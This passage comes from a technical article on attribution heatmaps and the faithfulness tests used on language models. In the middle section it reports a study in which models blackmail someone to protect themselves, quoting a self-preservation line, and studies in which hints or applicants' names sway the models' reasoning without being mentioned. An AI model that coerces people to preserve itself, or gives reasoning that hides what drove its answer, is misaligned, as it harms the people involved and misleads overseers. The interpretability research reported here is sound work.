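Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the logit, as a percentage of that change. The median over 60 questions was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so the usual advice to add points until the sum matches the change fails here. When Nguyen forced the router to keep the experts it had chosen for the real prompt, the gap fell to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. Freezing the experts removes most of the error, but the scores then describe a model that would use the same experts even for an empty prompt.

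For comparison, Nguyen tested Steerling-8B, a diffusion model that reuses the order in which it originally filled in the text. Its gap mostly shrank as the number of points grew, reaching 13% with 2,048 points in one version. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the generation process alone explains the result.

### Why this word and not that one

A heatmap for one token mixes the reasons for several decisions. Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". "From" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", and "dog" makes barking more likely than other activities. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That score explains the "-ing" ending but not why the model predicted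 "barking" rather than "crying".

They therefore explain the difference between two logits, one for the word that the model chose and one for an alternative, called the foil. With deletion, the contrastive score of input i is

S_i = [q(target) − q(target without i)] − [q(foil) − q(foil without i)]

where q is the logit. Evidence that helps both words equally cancels out. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" stands out. With "walking", which is just as natural for a dog, "stop" stands out instead, because people more often want to stop barking.

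The refund example works the same way. Suppose the policy also contains the sentence "We no longer offer 14-day returns", which lowers the logit for "14" by 1. Deleting one part at a time gives these scores:

| Part of the prompt | Logit of "30" | Log-probability of "30" | "30" rather than "14" | "30" rather than "60" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 30-day period in the policy | 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 2 |
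| The sentence about 14-day returns | 0 | 0.18 | 1 | 0 |

To test their method, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive scores generally matched this evidence better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The test assumes the model relies on the same evidence as a grammarian, so it partly measures how plausible the scores look to people.

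Ten graduate students in machine learning tried to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without a heatmap, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With deletion heatmaps, the contrastive version raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.6%. These gains are small for a task where random guessing is right 50% of the time.

Contrastive heatmaps also need a sensible foil, which is easy to find for "30" but hard for a long task that went wrong at some point. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined model failures on realistic benchmarks, including 300 by Qwen3-4B on GAIA2, a test of models that carry out tasks. Only 17% of those 300 cases were clean enough to analyse. The inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

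### Carrying influence through the model's own text

Methods usually explain a whole passage by adding up the scores for its tokens. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), for example, explains the joint log-probability of a span, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. But if a method scores only the prompt, adding more output tokens doesn't recover influence that reached the answer through sentences the model wrote earlier.

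*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that follows this indirect influence. Its graph links pieces of text, unlike the attribution graphs that other researchers draw between features inside a model. For each sentence the model writes, CAGE uses an existing method, such as deletion, to score all the earlier sentences, including the model's own. It then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1.

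Suppose the customer says she bought the product on 3 March, and the model works out the deadline in two steps (the weights are invented).

| Written sentence | Policy | Purchase date | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: "The refund period is 30 days." | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Step 2: "30 days after 3 March is 2 April." | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |
| Answer: "You can return it until 2 April." | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

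A heatmap of direct influence gives the policy 0 for the answer. CAGE multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths. The policy's influence on step 2 is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so its influence on the answer is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. The purchase date gets the remaining 0.56. For a whole text, the calculation is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where A contains the direct weights, A² covers paths with one sentence in between, and I is the identity matrix.

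Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. This measure assumes that the model relied equally on every relevant sentence. CAGE scored higher than the simple sum in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. The largest gain, 134%, raised the score from 0.196 to 0.458, so more than half of the relevant sentences still fell outside the expected range. In deletion tests, which remove the highest-scored sentences and check how far the probability of the output falls, CAGE did better in every comparison that Walker and Ewetz report.

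The scaling makes tiny raw scores look like large ones, as a stretched colour scale does, so CAGE can't show that the prompt hardly mattered and the answer came from training. Multiplying weights along a path can also show influence that wasn't there. If the policy affected only the wording of step 1, and step 2 used only the number from step 1, CAGE would still credit the policy for the answer. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction and don't claim that it reproduces the model's internal computation. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the idea of direct and indirect influence to models that reason about images.

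*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the negative scores and the original scale. It runs the model twice on the same finished response, once with the real prompt and once with neutral tokens in place of the parts to be explained, and measures how much the log-probability of the response changes. It then divides this change among the tokens, using the average slope between the two runs rather than the slope at one point, which an ordinary gradient uses. In the earlier example, where the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the average slope for an input of 2 is 0.5, so the input gets credit for its full effect of 1.

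Because the response includes the reasoning, the policy gets credit for making step 1 more likely, even if the policy had no direct effect on the final sentence. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace scored best on 10 of 13 tasks in one deletion test. Liang and colleagues compared it with six other methods, but not with CAGE.

### Which written steps changed the answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. CAGE and DeltaTrace analyse the text the model happened to write, but the model might have reached the same answer through different reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model write again from a chosen sentence onwards. It generates 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model writes a replacement, keeping only replacements with a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the difference between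 the distributions of final answers in the two sets, measured by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits with four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. The model reached it after deciding in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal. Resampling identified that sentence as the turning point. An older technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer, missed it because the model hadn't done the calculation at that point.

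Across the experiment, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations. The calculations may still have been necessary, but once the model had chosen a plan, it usually carried them out anyway, so their effect was attributed to the plan.

The experiment covered 20 chains of thought from one model, on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to individual sentences, measured the effect on later ones, and found an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results. They consider this substantial because the two techniques measure partly different things, but it is too low for one technique to replace the other.

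Resampling also takes a lot of computation. A chain of thought averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence would mean about 14,400 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the later text fixed, deletes one earlier step at a time and measures how much less likely each later step becomes. This takes about one run per step, but it explains only the existing text and can't show what the model would have written without the deleted step.

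### Written reasoning and the actual computation

All of these techniques can correctly show how one sentence affected another without showing why the model gave its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from their internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. Stopping the models at that point saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy, which suggests that much of the remaining text made little difference to the answer.

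On difficult science questions, the saving was at most 30%, and Boppana and colleagues found signs of genuine reasoning. Sudden changes of direction in the text also occurred almost only in responses where the probes detected large internal shifts. Wei and colleagues cite recent work in which written reasoning was more faithful on harder tasks, but also earlier evidence that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones. How much to trust a chain of thought therefore depends partly on the difficulty of the task.

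A stated reason can also have almost no effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. The models' reasoning sometimes included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A model may repeat the idea after such a sentence is deleted, so Macar and colleagues resampled until it no longer appeared anywhere. The decision to blackmail hardly changed, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. The stated motive is therefore a poor explanation, though something like self-preservation could still have influenced the model without appearing in the text.

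Conversely, an influence the model never mentions can shape its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they copied the beginning of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The model also wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is reconsidering, 30% less often when it was given a hint.

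Walker and Ewetz suggest removing weak links from CAGE's graphs to make them readable, but this can easily hide such a diffuse influence. A hint that slightly affects each of fifty sentences may have only weak links.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The name affected which arguments the model tended to write, and some of these, such as that the applicant was overqualified, strongly favoured rejection. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason in such decisions, so an employer who read the reasoning would find only arguments about qualifications.

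## How is a heatmap tested against the model?

Researchers can't check a heatmap against the true influences on a model's output, because those are unknown. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if researchers knew them, they wouldn't need to estimate them. If the highlighted words influenced the output, removing them should change it more than removing other words, so most tests check whether it does.

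### Removing the highlighted words, or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, published seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, together with two formulas for testing heatmaps:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(highlighted words only)

Here p is the probability of the model's original answer. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the answer depended on the highlighted words. A low sufficiency score is good because it means those words were almost enough on their own.

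Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative with a probability of 0.90, and a heatmap highlights a quarter of the words. Removing those words lowers the probability to 0.35, and keeping only those words gives 0.80. The table compares these results with those for a random quarter of the words (all numbers are invented).

| Words chosen | Without them | With only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
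|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The random row matters because some models lose confidence when any words are removed. If removing a random quarter of the words had lowered the probability to 0.40, random words would have a comprehensiveness of 0.50, and the heatmap's 0.55 would be barely better.

The result also depends on how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Deletion curves go further and remove words step by step, from the highest score to the lowest, until none are left. The area under the curve sums up the result:

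area = (1/K) Σ (p_{k−1} + p_k)/2

where K is the number of steps and p_k is the probability after step k.

| Share of words removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

A small area is good for a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts with an empty input and adds the highest-scored words first, so a large area is good. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.80, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.90, the area is 0.76. Adding words in random order gives 0.59 again, because on average the random insertion curve is the random deletion curve in reverse.

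DeYoung and colleagues compared several methods with random scores and got mixed results. On film reviews, the average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. On FEVER, where the model checks claims against source texts, it was 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for random scores. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, sufficiency was 0.583 for attention and 0.487 for random scores. Lower sufficiency is better, so the words with the most attention preserved the prediction worse than random words did.

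LIME did well on most of the datasets, but it has an advantage in a test that removes words because it computes its scores the same way. Huang and Chan similarly say that, in theory, no method should beat Value Zeroing in a deletion test based on probabilities, because it already measures the effect of blanking out each token.

### Text unlike anything in training

These tests share a weakness with heatmaps computed by deletion. The probability may fall because the text is broken rather than because evidence was lost, and the formulas can't distinguish the two causes.

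Hooker and colleagues measured how large this problem can be for images. Their model classified 76.68% of normal test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each image with a uniform value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the altered images, and the original model failed mainly because such images were unfamiliar.

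Text has the same problem if the tester replaces words with a mask symbol that was absent from the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that this makes explanations of normally trained models "socially misaligned", meaning that they violate people's expectations. Readers expect a heatmap to reflect the evidence in the text, not the model's response to an unfamiliar symbol.

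### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues propose to train new models on the altered data, a test they call ROAR (remove and retrain). It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the training and test data.
2. Replace the highest-scored t% of each image with a uniform value.
3. Train five new models from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Measure their average accuracy on the altered test data, A(t), and compare the drop A(0) − A(t) with the drop for random scores.

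A heatmap does well on this test if accuracy drops sharply when the features it ranks highest are removed. A check of the test itself used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and ranked the useless features highest. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as the useless features were removed, so the ordinary test, which doesn't retrain the model, would have given credit to the worst possible ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 useless features were gone.

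Three basic methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than random scores on three collections of photographs. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine heatmaps from many slightly noisy copies of the image, clearly beat random scores. The three basic methods include some of the most popular, though these results come from image classifiers rather than language models.

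ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each, or 2,700 models in total. Almost no one could repeat this with a large language model.

A bigger problem is that the heatmap explains the original model, not the new ones. Suppose the original model relies on "3 out of 10" to recognise a negative review, and the heatmap correctly highlights it. If the testers remove all such ratings, a new model can learn to use words like "dull" instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the heatmap fails the test despite being correct. Hooker and colleagues accept that the models differ, but argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed parts very likely mattered to the original model too. This seems right, but it means a ROAR result can support a heatmap more easily than it can refute one.

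*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in scores from ROAR and a related test, ROAD. Blurred heatmaps may score well because they mark whole patches of an image for removal, whereas scattered dots leave neighbouring pixels that a new model can use to guess what is missing.

### When the evidence appears twice

In the refund example, the probability of "30" was 0.84 with both documents, 0.82 without the returns policy, 0.81 without the handbook and 0.45 without either. Suppose a heatmap highlights only the policy, and the tester always leaves the customer's question in place. Comprehensiveness is 0.84 − 0.82 = 0.02, which suggests that the policy hardly mattered, but sufficiency is 0.84 − 0.81 = 0.03, which suggests that the policy was almost enough on its own.

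Both results are correct, but neither shows whether the model took the number from the policy. If the model did, the heatmap was faithful and still failed the comprehensiveness test. A heatmap that highlighted both documents would score 0.39 on comprehensiveness, even if the model had used only one of them.

Deletion curves have the same weakness, because the probability falls only when the last copy disappears. A heatmap that ranks the policy first and the handbook last gets a large area under the curve, which counts as a bad result. Retraining doesn't help, since a new model can learn from whichever copy remains. Hooker and colleagues propose removing different amounts of the input and looking for a sudden fall, which would suggest that several parts had carried the same information. This can show that there were copies, but not which one the model used.

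### Planting a cue

Researchers can also test a heatmap without removing evidence, by training a model whose reason for choosing a label they already know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by adding invented tokens to ordinary texts such as film reviews. In the simplest version, they copied some reviews, inserted either "#0" or "#1" into each copy and set its label to match the token, whatever the review said. They then trained one model on the original reviews plus these copies, and another on the original reviews alone.

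To check that the model had learned the cue, they tested both models on reviews that all contained one. Models trained with the cues were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained without them were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The rest of the text therefore didn't help to predict the label, and a faithful heatmap should give the planted token the highest score. Training with the cues lowered average accuracy on normal reviews by at most 0.6 percentage points.

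In a harder version, the order of two tokens determined the label. "#0" followed by "#1" meant one category, and the reverse meant the other. Bastings and colleagues also added a single token to some ordinary reviews without changing their labels, so that the model wouldn't treat every text with an odd token as a special case.

They score a heatmap in two ways:

precision@k = (number of cue tokens among the k highest-scored tokens) / k

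rank = how far down the list one has to go to find every cue token

where k is the number of tokens in the cue, and both numbers are averages over all the test texts. If a cue has two tokens and the heatmap ranks them 1st and 7th, precision is 1/2 and the rank is 7. High precision and a low rank are good.

Bastings and colleagues tested many versions of gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LIME. Some of the most popular versions did badly even with simple cues, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT, an older language model from Google. The choice of baseline, or of logits over probabilities, could change the results considerably. The methods also gave conflicting scores for an ordinary film review, in which the word "eastwood" scored highest with one method, in the middle with another and lowest with two more.

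Planted cues avoid both main objections to deletion, because the text stays complete and nothing else in it reveals the answer. But a token that determines the answer by itself is an easy case, whereas real evidence often consists of many weak hints, or of copies like the two refund documents.

### Soft masking

Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed a milder form of removal in 2024. Soft masking turns each score into a probability between 0 and 1 and draws lots for every token. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding in 80% of the trials, and in the other 20% its embedding becomes a list of zeros. The test then compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance:

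H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √(Σ_i (√p_i − √q_i)²)

This distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The scores are

Soft-NS = max(0, D_empty − D_keep) / D_empty

Soft-NC = D_remove / D_empty

D_empty is the distance when every embedding is zero, D_keep is the distance when high-scored tokens tend to be kept, and D_remove is the distance when they tend to be removed. Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness, and a high score is good on both. For example, if D_empty is 0.8 and D_keep is 0.2, Soft-NS is 0.75.

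*EvalxNLP*, a software package for comparing heatmaps, uses soft masking because Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) consider complete removal inaccurate. However, only the selection of words is soft. Each trial either keeps a token or removes it entirely, so the model still reads text with gaps. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the masked inputs may differ from natural text.

### More words, better scores

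Huang and Chan found another flaw in soft masking. Because the scores double as probabilities of survival, a method with high average scores keeps more words. The model then has more to work with, and Soft-NS rises even if the method picked the wrong words. They measured this on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
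| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat Integrated Gradients in the right-hand column, but they kept more than four times as many words. A reader who looked only at that column would conclude that random scores explain the model better than an established method does.

Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each score s_i to a power α, chosen so that

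(1/m) Σ s_i^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose method A gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and method B gives them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The ranking is the same, but A keeps two words on average and B keeps only 1.2. For π = 0.3, the correction squares A's scores, which turns them into exactly B's scores, and the two methods get the same result.

Huang and Chan repeated the test with π from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve. They used five datasets, including two in which the model writes free text. On sufficiency, every method beat random scores on average, with both Llama and Mistral. On comprehensiveness, several did not:

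| Method | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |
| Gradient times input | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.366 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.378 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |

On SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, random scores did better with Mistral than any of the eight real methods.

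Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about one half. In the SST2 curves for Llama, most did so on sufficiency when the test kept between 50% and 65% of the words, and some did so on comprehensiveness once it removed at least 60%. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. Either way, the test gives little evidence that a display highlighting only the top 10% of words is better than one highlighting a random 10%.

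### How far to trust the winner

Grad-ELLM is the only method that beat random scores on comprehensiveness with all three models. It is Huang and Chan's own method, and they set the number of layers it uses to whatever performed best for each dataset and model. Most of the other methods ran with default settings.

The Llama 8B averages also depend heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Soft-NC can exceed 1, and it ranged from 1.56 to 2.40 on BoolQ but stayed below 1 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention have the highest averages, at about 0.57 each, followed by Grad-ELLM at 0.55 and random scores at 0.50. Attention and Value Zeroing average lower than random scores on this model only when BoolQ is included.

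The ranking changes again if the model has to keep its original attention weights while it reads the masked text. Grad-ELLM then falls to seventh place out of nine on Llama 8B for comprehensiveness, and all but one of the real methods beat random scores. Both versions of the test are useful. With normal attention, a model that loses the returns policy can use the handbook instead, so the test measures what the model could do without the policy. With frozen attention, the model can't shift its attention to the handbook, so the test is closer to measuring what the model used in the original run, although freezing the attention also makes the model artificial.

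Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion tests, measuring how often the model changed its answer, so a higher number is better here. On IMDb with Llama, Integrated Gradients got 0.169, slightly below the 0.177 for random scores. It also did worse than random scores with Mistral.

### Matching the test to the question

Nguyen reports much better results for Integrated Gradients, using a test that makes the same five choices as the heatmap. The tester removes only parts that were eligible for a score and measures the same number that the heatmap explains. If the heatmap explains a whole sentence, the tester removes parts of the prompt and recalculates the probability of the original sentence. If the model wrote a new sentence instead, the test would measure something else. Without the policy, for example, the model might write "You have a month", which contains no "30" to measure.

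Nguyen tested next-token heatmaps on OLMoE by removing or adding up to 12 positions in the heatmap's order and comparing the results with five random orders. The heatmap's ranking beat the random orders for 91% of the output tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The scores on this model often failed to add up to the change in the logit, but the size of that gap was only weakly related to the test results, with rank correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Scores with the wrong sum can still rank the tokens usefully, so checking completeness is a poor substitute for a deletion test.

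These percentages count how often the heatmap did better, even by a small margin. Template tokens may also have helped the heatmap, since removing the marker at the start of the text could disrupt the model whatever the question was. The contrast with Huang and Chan's IMDb results may be partly due to the task, since a short factual question often depends on one or two words, while a film review can express the same opinion in many places.

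### Agreement with people

A much simpler test compares the heatmap with words that people have marked. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, compared six methods on five models that classify text. Three machine learning experts ranked the important words in 100 texts from each of two datasets, and the score measured how well each heatmap matched their rankings. For one text with n ranked words, the average precision is

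AP = (1/n) Σ P(k) × rel(k)

where rel(k) is 1 if the heatmap's word at rank k matches the experts' and 0 if it doesn't, and P(k) is the share of matches up to that rank. If the experts chose "dull", "boring" and "waste" and the heatmap has "dull", "film" and "waste", AP is (1 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.56. LIME achieved an average of 0.9685 on film reviews with the largest model, while attention got 0.0653.

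The figure of 0.9685 measures plausibility, though it looks like near-perfect accuracy. Its formula uses only the heatmap and the experts' choices, not the model's output. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT models trained on IMDb largely ignored the text of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A faithful heatmap would highlight the rating, but it would score badly if the experts had marked "dull" and "boring".

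DeYoung and colleagues found this difference in reports of medical trials. Attention matched human highlights far better than random scores did (0.506 versus 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But removing the words with the most attention had almost no effect on the prediction (a comprehensiveness of −0.002), perhaps partly because the model was poor at the task. In Dhaini and colleagues' own experiment on film reviews, SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, matched human highlights best, while DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, scored best overall on faithfulness.

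Mersha and colleagues also used three other measures, but these don't fill the gap. Robustness measures how little a heatmap changes when the text changes slightly, so a heatmap that always highlighted the first word could get a perfect score. Contrastivity measures how much the heatmaps for different categories differ, whether or not the model used the highlighted words. Consistency compares two copies of a model that started training from different random numbers, and checks whether larger differences in their attention weights go with larger differences in their heatmaps. Attention heatmaps scored 0.9999 for every model, as expected, because they consist of attention weights.

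## How reliable have heatmaps proved?

A heatmap method can do well in a deletion test and still be a poor guide in practice, for instance because its heatmaps contradict those of another respected method. Much of the evidence on such problems comes from image models and small classifiers tested between 2018 and 2022, and only some of it applies to today's language models.

### Scrambling the model

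An explanation of a model should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps for image classifiers meet this standard. They computed heatmaps for a trained model, then recomputed them as they replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the model had learned was left. In a second test, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels. Such a model can memorise its training images but only guesses on new ones, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

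Plain gradients passed a test of whether heatmaps change when the model's weights are randomized, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the model.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird in a test photo was still visible in the heatmap after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. The outline survives because both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its distance from a baseline. A black pixel with a value of 0 therefore gets a score of 0 whatever the weights are, as long as any baseline used is also black. Someone judging by eye could mistake the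 heatmap of a randomized model for a real explanation.

Critics soon showed that a method can fail this test even when it isn't flawed. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different heatmaps for the trained and the random network. In another experiment they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures, and the heatmaps highlighted whichever the network had learned to identify, the shape or the digit.

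A method can also pass the scrambling test without being any good. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that heatmaps of random noise get excellent results on it, because two sets of random numbers never resemble each other. They also tested methods by covering parts of images with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the output much better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did, which is almost the reverse of the ranking from the scrambling test.

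Binder and colleagues explain that scrambling only the upper layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, nothing above them can depend on it, so a faithful heatmap must leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. Sarpong and Commey call the scrambling tests necessary but not sufficient. Given Binder and colleagues' results, even "necessary" seems too strong unless the tester scrambles the whole model.

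On text, Integrated Gradients did better. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, trained BERT to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then scrambled it layer by layer. The median similarity between the heatmaps from before and after scrambling was close to 0, meaning almost no resemblance. Kokhlikyan and colleagues think that positive and negative contributions cancel out when the method adds up the scores within a token's embedding, so no outline of the input survives. The result is encouraging, but they used only about ten sentences, and their BERT classified text rather than writing it.

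### When two methods disagree

Users often run several methods on the same output and get conflicting heatmaps. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

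Almost all of them considered the raw scores of different methods impossible to compare, so Krishna and colleagues measure disagreement by the top k features, their order and their signs. Here are two invented heatmaps for the refund answer, with k = 4:

| Rank | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "30" (+) | "30" (+) |
| 2 | "days" (+) | "refund" (+) |
| 3 | "return" (+) | "return" (−) |
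| 4 | "refund" (+) | "period" (+) |

Three of the four words appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 3/4. Only "30" and "return" have the same rank, so rank agreement is 2/4. Sign agreement is also 2/4, because "return" has opposite signs in the two lists. Only "30" matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 1/4. Two other measures compare the order of features that the user selects.

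Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six methods, four datasets and a range of models, from simple statistical formulas to image networks, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

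Two methods can give different results without either being wrong, as the scores of 0 and 2 for the refund documents showed. Even a single method's results can change with the number it explains. When Nguyen switched between the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same token, any two of the resulting lists shared only 43% to 60% of their top five prompt tokens on average. Before comparing two methods, users should therefore check that both explain the same number and use the same baseline.

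Agreement between methods is weak evidence too. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agreed with each other on all three refund formulas, but neither could tell the formulas apart. According to *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of explanations for text summaries, Neely and colleagues had earlier found a low correlation between attention and newer methods such as SHAP. They also questioned whether a high correlation would have shown that attention was a valid explanation.

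Faithfulness tests have not yet settled which heatmap to trust for language models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports the best results for its own method on every model and task, and often low or even negative sufficiency for Integrated Gradients. Huang and Chan's corrected test gave Integrated Gradients better sufficiency scores, but the developers' own method again came first on comprehensiveness. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that evaluators can adjust a test's settings until the result suits them. This need not be deliberate, since developers naturally spend more time on the settings of a new method than on those of its rivals.

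### Small changes to the input or the model

Seth and Sankarapu also say that slight variations in the input can produce very different explanations. Whether this is a fault depends on what the model did. Suppose a customer asks "What is the refund window?" instead of "How long do I have to return this?", and the heatmap shifts from the returns policy to the handbook. If the model took the number from the handbook this time, the change in the heatmap is accurate. A test that rewords the input therefore also has to check whether the model's behaviour changed, for example by removing each document under both wordings.

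A heatmap can also be stable without being informative. Kokhlikyan and colleagues shifted the embeddings of ten sentences very slightly and measured how much the Integrated Gradients heatmaps changed. The measured change was 0.33 for the trained BERT and 0.28 after they scrambled everything above its lowest layer, so the heatmaps were slightly steadier for a model that had lost most of what it had learned.

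A ranking can also become wrong when the model changes. Suppose a company retrains its assistant, and the new version answers just as well but relies more on the handbook, whereas the old one relied more on the policy. A ranking that keeps the same order for both versions is wrong for one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a more general result for features that tend to occur together: no ranking can be faithful, stay the same across equally good models and put every pair of features in order. The user can avoid the conflict by leaving the two documents tied, which is less informative but may be less misleading.

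### Why a score may be no better than a guess

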